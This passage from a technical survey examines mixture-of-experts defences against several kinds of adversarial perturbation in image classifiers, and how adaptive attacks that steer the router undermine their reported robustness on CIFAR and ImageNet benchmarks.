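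MoRE's advantage is clearer when fog and snow are added to the perturbation types. MSD is left out of this comparison because it can't handle weather perturbations. The last column gives the accuracy of the specialist for each row.

| Attack | MAX | AVG | MoRE | Matching specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 69.88 | 66.20 | 83.12 | 95.25 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 37.85 | 33.59 | 47.03 | 47.97 |
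| PGD, ℓ∞ | 37.40 | 31.04 | 40.86 | 48.01 |
| Fog | 60.75 | 59.43 | 65.21 | 88.44 |
| Snow | 53.04 | 49.60 | 61.97 | 82.69 |

Adding the weather types lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD by 1.1 points for MoRE, 5.0 for MAX and 9.3 for AVG. Separate experts therefore preserved existing robustness much better than shared parameters did, at least under these attacks. But MoRE is more than 20 points behind the specialists on fog and snow. Fog changes a photograph so visibly that a gate should be able to detect it, and giving all the weight to the fog specialist would then yield about 88% accuracy.

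Xu and colleagues did not test ℓ1 attacks or AutoAttack, report union accuracy, or try an attack designed to cause misrouting. Their abstract also mentions Tiny-ImageNet, but their results cover only CIFAR-10. The lack of AutoAttack results is a serious gap, because PGD can badly overestimate the robustness of a mixture. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues attacked a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 52.5% under 50-step PGD but 14.3% under AutoAttack.

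When Hou and Liu trained MoRE themselves, it reached 41.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, close to the original figure. A single ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 did better at all four attack radii they tried, with a fifth of the parameters. But they used only ℓ∞ attacks, so their comparison doesn't cover the variety of perturbation types that Xu and colleagues designed MoRE to handle.

### Experts for attack algorithms

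Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, split their experts by attack algorithm instead of by norm. Of their nine ResNet-18 experts, one trains on clean images, four on PGD, and four on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-sized step in the direction that raises the loss. Both attacks are ℓ∞-bounded. The FGSM experts train with random radii from 0.01 to 0.09, and the PGD experts train at 8/255 with a random number of steps from 10 to 50. The four experts in each group are trained the same way and differ only by chance. All nine then train jointly with a soft gate on clean, FGSM and PGD versions of each batch.

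An expert for a norm ball has the well-defined task of resisting every perturbation in the ball. An FGSM expert has no separate set of perturbations to resist, because every FGSM perturbation of size 8/255 or less also lies in the ball that PGD searches. Training on the two attacks may not produce different specialists either. In Meymani and Razavi-Far's tests, a network trained on FGSM was 58.1% accurate under 50-step PGD, and one trained on PGD was 58.3% accurate.

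The mixture takes a weighted sum of raw class scores, which have no upper limit, so an expert with a low weight can still decide the answer. Suppose an attack gives a wrong class a lead of 20 in the clean expert's scores, while a robust expert gives the right class a lead of 2. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the wrong class wins by 2.0 to 1.8. Joint training can reduce this risk by shrinking the clean expert's scores, but the gate's weights alone don't show how much influence each expert has.

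On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 91.2% accurate on clean images and 64.4% accurate under 50-step PGD at 8/255. The best earlier mixture in the comparison, SoE, reached 62.3% under the same attack. But the attack appears to have been far too weak. An undefended ResNet-18 was still 37.0% accurate under it, whereas Xu et al. and Hou and Liu both measured 0.0% for such a model under PGD at that radius.

A second inconsistency supports the same conclusion. The network trained on PGD was 41.5% accurate under FGSM at radius 0.03, but 58.3% accurate under PGD at the slightly larger radius of 8/255. PGD's ball contains all of those FGSM perturbations, so a working PGD attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. The 64.4% is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Meymani and Razavi-Far also left a full ablation to future work, so it is unclear whether dividing the experts by algorithm helped.

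### When some experts stay weak

Adversarial training of a whole mixture doesn't guarantee that each expert becomes robust, because an expert with little weight has little effect on the loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues observed the consequences in a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean and robust accuracy both fell sharply between the 80th and 90th epochs, which they attribute to the router switching to an expert that was still weak.

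Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the expert with the second-highest weight gives different outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image. With top-1 routing, this raised accuracy under PGD from 53.7% to 69.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. The size of the gain is uncertain because PGD overestimated the robustness of their undefended mixture by so much. The problem the penalty addresses is likely to be worse when experts specialize in different norms, since training an expert against one norm can leave it weak against the others.

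### Robust CurveMoE

Zhang and Wang avoid very weak experts by choosing them from a family of networks that lies between an ℓ1 specialist and an ℓ∞ specialist. The idea comes from research on mode connectivity, which treats each network's list of parameters as a point in parameter space. Networks on the straight line between two separately trained networks often perform badly, but a suitable curve can connect the two through networks that all have a low loss.

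Zhang and Wang use a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, with t between 0 and 1

Here θ₁ holds the parameters of the ℓ1 specialist and θ₂ those of the ℓ∞ specialist. The bend ω has as many parameters as either network and pulls the curve away from the straight line between θ₁ and θ₂. The formula gives the ℓ1 specialist at t = 0, the ℓ∞ specialist at t = 1, and ¼θ₁ + ½ω + ¼θ₂ at t = 0.5.

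Zhang and Wang train the curve by changing only ω. For each batch, they draw a random t, build the network φ(t), attack it with MSD over all three norms, and adjust ω to lower the loss. On the trained curve, ℓ1 robustness is greatest towards the ℓ1 end and ℓ∞ robustness towards the ℓ∞ end. ℓ2 robustness peaks at two places in between, which fits the earlier finding that networks robust to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are also somewhat robust to ℓ2.

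To save time, they update only 30% of the numbers in ω and freeze the rest. They prove that the resulting increase in loss is at most

(L/2) × ‖the movement that the frozen parameters would have made‖²

where L limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. The defender should therefore freeze the parameters that would have moved least. Since nobody knows these before training, Zhang and Wang keep the parameters with the largest squared gradients at the start. This cut the time for training the curve by 36% and lowered accuracy by less than a point on clean images and on each norm. Freezing the same share at random lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.4 points.

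#### Choosing the experts

Let A_p(t) be the accuracy of φ(t) on validation images under ℓp attacks. Zhang and Wang sample points along the curve and rate each by its worst norm:

A_rob(t) = min over p of A_p(t), with p = 1, 2 or ∞

A point remains a candidate only if

A_rob(t) ≥ (the highest A_rob on the curve) − τ

where the tolerance τ is 2 percentage points. From the candidates, they choose the most accurate network on clean images and the most accurate under each norm. The following invented curve shows how the rule works.

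| t | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Worst norm | Candidate at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 33 | 34 | 9 | 9 | no |
| 0.3 | 58 | 27 | 36 | 16 | 16 | yes |
| 0.5 | 56 | 24 | 35 | 18 | 18 | yes |
| 0.7 | 57 | 17 | 37 | 20 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 55 | 8 | 35 | 21 | 8 | no |

The endpoint at t = 0 has the best ℓ1 accuracy, but its ℓ∞ accuracy of 9% rules it out. The network at t = 0.3 becomes the ℓ1 expert instead, with ℓ1 accuracy 6 points lower and ℓ∞ accuracy 7 points higher. It is also the clean expert, while the network at t = 0.7 is both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ expert. The rule allows one network to fill several expert roles. With τ = 10, both endpoints would qualify. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, a looser tolerance raised accuracy under most ordinary attacks but made the mixture more vulnerable to an attacker who steers images to the wrong expert.

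#### Assembling the mixture

Four complete networks would use a lot of memory, so only three layers have separate versions for the four experts. Zhang and Wang choose the layers whose parameters have the largest gradients under adversarial attack, averaged over the three norms. The other layers all come from one base network, the candidate closest on average to the four experts in parameter space.

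Each of the three layers has its own router, as in gated batch normalization, but with top-1 routing. An image can therefore take any of 4³ = 64 paths through the network. Zhang and Wang then fine-tune the experts and routers while the shared layers stay frozen. The loss is

0.4 × (loss on clean images) + 0.6 × (loss on images attacked with MSD)

This loss contains no labels for perturbation types. The name "ℓ1 expert" therefore describes where that expert's parameters came from, and the router can send any image to it. Zhang and Wang don't report how often each expert receives each type. They tried adding a loss that spreads images evenly among the experts, as is common in mixtures, but it didn't consistently help.

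#### Union accuracy on two datasets

Zhang and Wang tested the mixture with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and with a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. They used the usual radii for CIFAR-100, and radii of 75 in ℓ1, 2 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet-100. ERMC is an earlier defence based on mode connectivity. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

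| Dataset | Defence | Clean images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72 | 24.85 | 33.16 | 17.63 | 15.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.65 | 17.42 | 35.90 | 18.32 | 15.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34 | 28.40 | 36.48 | 19.71 | 18.23 |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90 | 62.10 | 49.80 | 38.20 | 35.84 |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.22 | 42.18 | 50.68 | 40.46 | 37.52 |
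| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58 | 67.62 | 54.34 | 41.96 | 39.65 |

Robust CurveMoE is best in every column. It raises union accuracy over ERMC from 15.86% to 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.52% to 39.65% on ImageNet-100. These gains are modest, but the evaluation is stronger than MoRE's, with AutoAttack, all three norms and true union accuracy. The improvements over the better baseline are largest in ℓ1 (3.6 and 5.5 points). They are only 1.4 and 1.5 points in ℓ∞, the norm that limits union accuracy on both datasets. Using separate experts in five layers instead of three raised union accuracy further.

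Zhang and Wang describe their defence as the first against several norms designed specifically for mixtures of experts, but MoRE combined ℓ2 and ℓ∞ experts five years earlier. Their comparison leaves out gated batch normalization and PROTECTOR, so it doesn't show whether experts from a curve work better than other forms of routing. It also doesn't separate the effect of routing from that of extra training. On CIFAR-100, the two endpoints each train for 150 epochs, followed by 50 epochs for the curve and 50 for the mixture.

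### Generated specialists, adapters and merged networks

Some related designs reduce the resources that specialists need or do without a learned router. In *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023) train one hypernetwork per norm. Each hypernetwork is a small network that generates the convolution weights of a larger one. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this saves about 80% of the parameters. At test time, the system keeps the answer with the lowest entropy, which comes from the most confident specialist.

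Choosing the expert with the lowest predictive entropy needs no router training, but relying on confidence is risky under attack. Suppose that, under an ℓ1 perturbation, the ℓ1 specialist assigns 70% probability to the right class and the ℓ∞ specialist assigns 99% to a wrong one. Their entropies are 0.61 and 0.06, so the system chooses the wrong answer. Standard attacks raise the loss, which tends to produce such confident errors in a vulnerable network.

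Hou and Liu replace separate specialists with an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a shared network. Theirs takes the ℓ∞ radius ε as input and computes a scale and a shift for each channel:

output = (1 + Γ(ε)) × F(x) + B(ε)

where F(x) is the channel's usual output. This resembles a batch normalization branch with its own scale and shift, except that ε can vary continuously, so the network needs no separate branch for each radius. The adapter adds 4.6% to the parameters of a ResNet-18.

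The user has to supply the radius, and Hou and Liu leave estimating it to future work. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over clean images and four attack radii was 74.7% with the correct radius and 73.1% with the adapter always set to 8/255. A router that estimated the radius perfectly would therefore add only 1.5 points on average over that fixed setting, mostly on clean images. A bad estimate could reduce accuracy far more, since accuracy at 8/255 fell from 45.2% to 11.7% when the adapter was set for clean images.

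Other adapters correspond to attacks or training methods. *Elytra* (2025) trains a separate low-rank adapter, a small trainable correction to a large vision model's weights, for each attack algorithm. Each adapter can defend against the attack it was trained for, but a deployed model has to withstand many attacks. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) generates one low-rank adapter per adversarial training method and learns how much of each to merge into the model.

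*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly merges two experts by averaging their parameters during training. Both experts are image encoders from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One uses text to learn robustness, and the other learns to keep the features of attacked images close to those of clean ones. The merged encoder processes every image with the same parameters, so an attacker has no router to manipulate, but the defence cannot choose a different expert for each image.

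## How an attacker can target the router

Accuracy figures for separate specialists describe a routed defence only if the attacker ignores the router. An adaptive attacker has no reason to do so. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs once the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it and respecting only the agreed limits on the perturbation. Against a routed defence, the attacker therefore knows the parameters of the router and of every expert. With hard routing, they look for a perturbation δ in the allowed set S such that

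f_k(x + δ) ≠ y, where k = r(x + δ)

Here r is the router, f_k is the expert it selects and y is the true label. The router and the expert receive the same δ, which causes the trade-off that Maini and colleagues proved for PROTECTOR.

### What a valid test requires

A valid test attacks the router and experts as one composed function, under the same norm limits as any other defence. If a tester computes perturbations against a single expert and then feeds them to the whole system, the measured accuracy will be too high, because this simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the router. Using one perturbation for the router and another for the expert makes the measured accuracy too low, because it gives the attacker two perturbation budgets.

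The tester then has to combine the results image by image, as for union accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting the best attack on each image, and here the attacks to compare include those aimed at each expert.

A search over the whole function can still fail, and running it with a very large radius is a good way to check. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence for MNIST that kept some accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.5. An attacker with that radius can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so the attack must have missed some adversarial perturbations.

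### Why hard routing blocks gradients

Suppose the input is a single number x that starts at 0, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The router selects expert A when x is above −0.5 and expert B when it is below. Expert A's margin, the score of the correct class minus that of the best wrong class, is 2 − x. Expert B is always wrong, with a margin of −1. The attacker can therefore cause a misclassification by moving x below −0.5. But at x = 0 the gradient comes from expert A, whose margin falls as x rises, so PGD increases x. It stops at x = 1, where the correct class still leads by 1.

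The usual remedy is to replace the hard choice with a soft one while computing gradients. In the example, let expert A have the weight

w = 1/(1 + exp(−c(x + 0.5)))

where c controls how sharp the switch is. The attacker now tries to lower the weighted margin w(2 − x) − (1 − w). With c = 2, its slope at the start is +0.45, so the attacker moves left, and the real router passes the input to expert B. With c = 10, the slope is −0.79 and the attacker moves right again. A soft substitute that copies the hard router too closely has the same problem as the original.

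Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, give a bound that explains this. For two experts with soft routing, where the router scores expert i by multiplying the input by a vector sᵢ, the router's contribution to the gradient has size

p(1 − p) × |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖

where p is the first expert's weight. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the weights are equal and only 0.01 when p = 0.99. The router therefore affects the gradient most where it is undecided and the experts disagree.

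The attacker can use the soft router in two ways. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real, hard router in the forward pass and the soft one only to compute gradients. The attacker can instead build perturbations on a fully soft version of the mixture, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did. This reduced the accuracy of their mixture trained on clean images to 46.0%, compared with 52.5% under ordinary PGD. For their mixture with ordinary adversarial training, accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 53.7% under ordinary PGD.

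The attacker can also avoid choosing one expert by targeting each in turn, which takes one attack per expert. This is practical for PROTECTOR, which has a single router. It is still manageable for Robust CurveMoE, which has 64 paths, but a network with four branches in each of 19 layers has 4¹⁹ paths, or about 275 billion. An attacker could then target only the paths that use the same branch in every layer.

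A router can also be tested with attacks that don't rely on the exact gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used one against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Like a top-1 router, it makes the network's output jump as the input changes. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training would have achieved without the defence.

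### A joint loss for router and expert

To target expert k, the attacker can maximize a loss with one term for the expert and one for the router:

J_k(δ) = M_k(x + δ) + λ × min(0, s_k(x + δ) − max over j ≠ k of s_j(x + δ))

M_k is expert k's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the right one, so a positive value means the expert is wrong. Cross-entropy could replace M_k as the classification loss. The router produces the scores s₁, s₂ and so on. The second term is negative while the router selects another expert and zero once it selects expert k. The weight λ determines how much expert error the attacker will give up to get the input routed to expert k.

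The following invented perturbations all lie within the budget:

| Perturbation | Expert k's error margin M_k | Router's lead for expert k | Attack succeeds | J_k at λ = 0 | J_k at λ = 1 | J_k at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | −1.0 | no | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.5 | 3.0 | no | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With λ at 0 or 1, the attacker prefers perturbation A, which would fool expert k but never reaches it. B scores highest for any λ above 3. Without the cap at zero, C would score 14.5 at λ = 5, and the attacker would choose it even though it steers the router perfectly but does not fool any expert. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of flaw in many evaluations, where even a perfect optimizer could have maximized the loss without producing a successful attack.

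If λ is very large, PGD's early steps almost entirely target the router, and the attack may end up at an input where expert k is hard to fool. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so a careful tester tries several and keeps the strongest attack for each image.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) discusses the same difficulty for a classifier protected by a detector, a second network that flags attacked images. Adding the two networks' losses can fail because their gradients may conflict. The paper uses two alternatives from earlier work. Selective PGD works only on the goals that the attack has not yet met, and Orthogonal PGD removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal.

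If the gradient for fooling the expert is (1, 0) and the gradient for steering the router is (−0.8, 0.6), following their sum, (0.2, 0.6), increases the expert's error only slightly. Removing the component along the router's gradient from the expert's gradient leaves (0.36, 0.48), which still increases the expert's error and, for small steps, doesn't change the routing.

### Bounds for a top-1 router

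Call an expert reachable for an image if some perturbation in S makes the router select it. The image is certainly safe if every reachable expert classifies it correctly under all perturbations in S. It is lost if at least one perturbation fools the expert that the router selects for it. This gives two bounds on robust accuracy:

share of images on which all reachable experts are robust ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − share of images on which an attack succeeded

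The gap contains images for which a reachable expert can be fooled, but perhaps only by perturbations that the router sends to other experts. Any benefit from the trade-off between steering and fooling must come from these images. In Tramèr and Boneh's data model, almost all images are of this kind for the toy router, because it never sends a specialist the perturbations that would fool it. The system can therefore be more accurate than its best specialist, since different experts can cover different parts of S.

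The lower bound on accuracy can be very low. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the three ResNet-20 specialists that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had accuracies of 0.0% (ℓ1), 19.3% (ℓ2) and 42.1% (ℓ∞). If an attacker can make the router choose any of the three on every image, the bound is 0%. If the attacker can make it choose either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ specialist, but never the ℓ1 specialist, the bound is at most 19.3%.

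A simple model fills in the range between perfect routing and none. Let r be the share of images for which one ℓ∞ perturbation can both reach the ℓ1 specialist and fool it. If these images are no easier or harder than the rest for the ℓ∞ specialist, and the other images all go to that specialist, accuracy is

42.1% × (1 − r)

On the same network, the shared model trained with MSD was 38.0% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks. The routed system falls below it when r exceeds 4.1/42.1, or about 10%. This threshold depends heavily on which images the attacker can misroute:

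| Images the attacker can misroute | Accuracy in per cent | Share at which MSD draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones the ℓ∞ specialist would get right | 42.1 − 100r | 4.1% |
| A random selection | 42.1(1 − r) | 9.7% |
| First the ones it would get wrong anyway | 42.1 up to r = 57.9%, then 100(1 − r) | 62.0% |

The last row is more plausible than it may look, because an image near a class boundary may also be easy to misroute. But the thresholds in the first two rows are low. The first gate in Liu and colleagues' network mislabelled 15% of ℓ∞ images even when it had trained on that kind of attack. Not all of those errors would send the image to an expert with no robustness, but an attacker who aims for such errors should find more.

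### Detectors, broken defences and deferral

Detectors closely resemble routers, since both are networks that classify perturbations. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten detection methods. One was a separate network that recognized 98% of attacked MNIST images when the attacker was unaware of it. They merged the classifier and detector into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was the highest exactly when the detector flagged the input. Their ordinary attack succeeded every time on this function. The average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 2.31 on MNIST and by less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

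Having to fool a second network thus made the attack only slightly harder. The attackers attribute much of their success to the loss, which they scaled so that it did not vary by orders of magnitude. Otherwise, no constant would have balanced the attack's goals. Setting λ in an attack on a router requires the same care. However, the detector had been trained only on fixed adversarial examples, and the classifier had no adversarial training at all. Lapid and colleagues trained detectors on perturbations optimized to fool both networks and found these detectors much harder to evade, with no loss of clean accuracy.

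Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defence that relied on the peculiarities of standard attacks, as a router trained on one attack per norm may do. The defence measured how much a classifier's scores changed when random noise was added to the image. PGD tends to produce unusually confident errors, while attacks that seek the smallest perturbation stop close to a class boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. The defence had a reported detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 17% by making the attacked image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class, and to zero when the attack also accounted for the noise. A similar attack on a router could make the attacked image's features inside the router match those of an image with a different perturbation type.

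Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined. The designers had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence. Surviving an off-the-shelf adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a routed system is robust, unless the tester has adapted the attack to the router. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training among the few defences that survive adaptive tests.

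#### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Theory also gives a reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for perturbations of size ε can be turned into a robust classifier for perturbations of size ε/2. The argument also applies to a router that guards an undefended clean expert, if every image the router sends elsewhere counts as rejected.

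Given an attacked image z, the defender searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the router accepts, meaning one it sends to the clean expert, and returns that expert's label. If z is within ε/2 of a clean image x that the router accepts, the search will find x or another accepted image. Any image it finds is within ε of x, where by assumption the clean expert labels all accepted images correctly, so the returned label is right.

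The search is far too slow to use, but it makes a good plausibility check. A router that kept 90% of images safe in this way at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of their claims implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers. The result doesn't directly limit a router that chooses only among adversarially trained specialists, because such a system never rejects an image.

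#### Attacks on allocation

Learning to defer is a closer match for the routing decision itself. In these systems, an allocation function called a rejector sends each query to a model or to one of several experts, who may be people. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) define two attacks on the rejector in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. An untargeted attack pushes the query away from the best model or expert, while a targeted attack pushes it towards one the attacker chooses, perhaps an expert who earns a fee per query. They found existing systems highly vulnerable to both.

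These attacks compute each agent's cost on the original input, so the attacker only has to change where the query is routed. An attack on a routed defence also has to make the expert give a wrong output.

### Router and expert robustness under one norm

Several studies separate the robustness of the router from that of the experts in mixtures trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet-18 mixtures with two experts per layer, each using half the layer's channels. They first trained only the routers against attacks and left the other weights as they were after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0% to 37.6%. An adversarially trained network the size of a single path through the mixture reached 47.7%.

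Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each attack changed which experts the router selected in any layer. Their figures imply the following breakdown, in per cent of test images.

| Effect on routing | Right label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same experts in every layer | 31.7 | 44.5 | 76.3 |
| Different expert in at least one layer | 5.9 | 17.8 | 23.7 |
| All images | 37.6 | 62.4 | 100 |

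Most successful attacks didn't change the routing, so a stable router isn't enough to protect weak experts. Accuracy was 42% when the routing stayed the same and 25% when it changed. Misrouting may not have caused the extra errors, since some images may be easier both to misroute and to misclassify. PGD receives no gradient through the router's hard choice of expert, so a better attack might change the routing more often.

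When Chen and colleagues then trained the experts against attacks as well, overall accuracy improved but the routers became less robust. Their method, AdvMoE, therefore alternates between updating the routers against attacks on the current experts and updating the experts against attacks on the current routers. The table compares AdvMoE with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Network (ResNet-18) | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
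|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size single network | 83.0 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| Single network the size of one path | 80.2 | 48.1 | 42.2 |
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 78.8 | 45.6 | 40.4 |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 80.2 | 51.8 | 45.1 |

With ordinary training, the mixture was less robust than a single network the size of one path. AdvMoE made it more robust than that smaller network, and it slightly outperformed the full-size network with about a quarter of the compute. But on a WideResNet-28-10, its lead over the full-size network shrank from 4.0 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack.

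Zhang, Xu and colleagues attacked the experts and the router of a mixture separately. To attack the experts, they searched for a perturbation while holding the routing weights at their values for the clean image. To attack the router, they held the experts' outputs fixed instead. They then tested each perturbation on the complete system. The mixture trained on clean images had the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

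| Target of the attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mixture | 52.5 | 14.3 |
| Experts only | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Router only | 54.7 | 55.2 |

PGD on the whole mixture missed adversarial examples for about half the images, although an attack on the whole should be at least as strong as one on its parts. PGD with a soft router still left 46.0% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the expert attack, so the hard choice can't have been the only obstacle. After ordinary adversarial training the pattern reversed, and PGD on the whole mixture left 53.7% accuracy, against 73.9% for the expert attack and 78.9% for the router attack. A tester who ran only one kind of attack would have badly overestimated the robustness of one of these two mixtures.

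Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are much more vulnerable than the router. Their attack on the router doesn't support this well, because all four experts had learned the same task. Switching between them on a clean image therefore seldom produces a wrong label, even if the switch is easy to cause. If the experts were trained for different norms, an attacker would steer the input towards an expert with a particular weakness, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues didn't try.

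Puigcerver and colleagues measured how often attacks changed which experts were selected in a vision transformer with 32 experts per mixture layer. In the first such layer, PGD changed up to about a fifth of the selections, and the stronger APGD changed up to about half. The mixture was still more accurate under attack than a single network that used similar compute. The researchers infer that experts give similar outputs near the router's boundaries, so it hardly matters which one processes the input. Attacking the loss that spreads inputs evenly among experts gave no real advantage. This similarity may not protect a mixture of specialists for different norms, because that defence relies on the experts behaving differently.

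A router can also fail to use its experts' robustness. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced blocks of a ResNet-18 with mixtures of experts and adversarially trained the network on CIFAR-100. When they bypassed the router and sent every image to one fixed expert, some experts were more accurate under PGD than the complete mixture. The best beat an ordinary ResNet-18 by 7.5 points. These experts came from networks whose router had used only a few experts during training, and Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that the concentrated adversarial training made them robust. Picking the best of up to 32 experts after the test inflates the result, but the router clearly wasn't choosing the most robust path.

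### Misrouting under noise

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) analyses when specialization helps in a linear model. Each expert uses its own group of features, and random noise affects all the groups. Noise from every group affects a dense model's output, whereas a correctly chosen expert uses only the relevant group. On ImageNet photographs with strong Gaussian noise, a mixture was 59.7% accurate and a dense network 46.6%, although they were almost equal on clean images. The mixture received larger versions of the photographs, which may explain part of the difference.

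Misrouting can reverse the experts' advantage over the dense model. Suppose there are two experts, each needed equally often and each using one feature, and the right answer equals the relevant feature. The features have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The best coefficient is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for each expert and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 on both features for the dense model. Suppose a perturbation then adds a signal 1.5 times the usual size to the irrelevant feature, and the router selects the wrong expert.

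| Mean squared error | Chosen expert | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct routing, no added signal | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Misrouting caused by the added signal | 2.60 | 1.33 |

The dense model still receives the relevant feature, but the wrong expert does not use it. If the perturbation affects more than about 9.5% of inputs, the dense model has the lower average error. The ResNet-20 specialists have a similar threshold, 10%. The closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence, but they have a similar cause, which is that correct routing helps a little on most inputs while each misrouting does much more harm.

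## What attacks on the router have shown about the published designs

By the estimate above, misrouting about one ℓ∞-attacked image in ten could cancel the advantage of specialists over a shared model. A defence against several norms therefore needs to be tested against an attacker who tries to cause misrouting. Zhang and Wang attacked the router and an expert of Robust CurveMoE together, while Liu and colleagues attacked the gates and the branches of gated batch normalization (GBN) separately. There is less evidence on PROTECTOR and MoRE.

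### Steering images to the ℓ1 expert of Robust CurveMoE

The attack on Robust CurveMoE uses ℓ∞ perturbations and targets the ℓ1 expert, which may be weak against them. It maximizes a joint loss:

(classification loss of the ℓ1 expert) + 0.8 × (a term that pushes the router towards that expert)

Zhang and Wang ran it at three values of τ, the tolerance for how far an expert's worst-norm accuracy may fall below the best on the curve. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the relative drop from the ordinary ℓ∞ test to the targeted attack.

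| Dataset | τ | Clean images | ℓ1, AutoAttack | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ∞, targeted at the ℓ1 expert | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 58.34 | 28.40 | 19.71 | 14.58 | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 61.28 | 31.15 | 21.45 | 9.96 | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 62.73 | 31.65 | 22.29 | 9.74 | 56% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 73.58 | 67.62 | 41.96 | 38.18 | 9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 | 73.86 | 68.14 | 42.85 | 31.79 | 26% |
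| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 73.84 | 69.29 | 47.53 | 15.67 | 67% |

Setting τ = 10 is the worst choice on both datasets under the targeted attack, but a defender who looked only at the AutoAttack columns would choose it because it gives the highest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ accuracy on both. The looser limit admits more specialized experts, which help when the router works as intended but do more harm when an attacker controls it.

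It isn't entirely clear whether the targeted figures measure the accuracy of the whole system on these perturbations, with the router making its own choice, or the accuracy of the ℓ1 expert alone. The first seems more likely, because the routing term in the loss would serve no purpose if the router's choice didn't count, and because Zhang and Wang describe the result as a weakness that joint attacks can exploit and ordinary tests may miss. However, they call the number "targeted-expert accuracy", which suggests the second.

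If this result is correct, and the attack used the same radii as the ordinary test, the published union accuracies are too high. Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any single attack, so the default system (τ = 2) would have a union accuracy of at most 14.58% on CIFAR-100, where the paper reports 18.23%. That limit is below both baselines, ERMC (15.86%) and MSD (15.21%).

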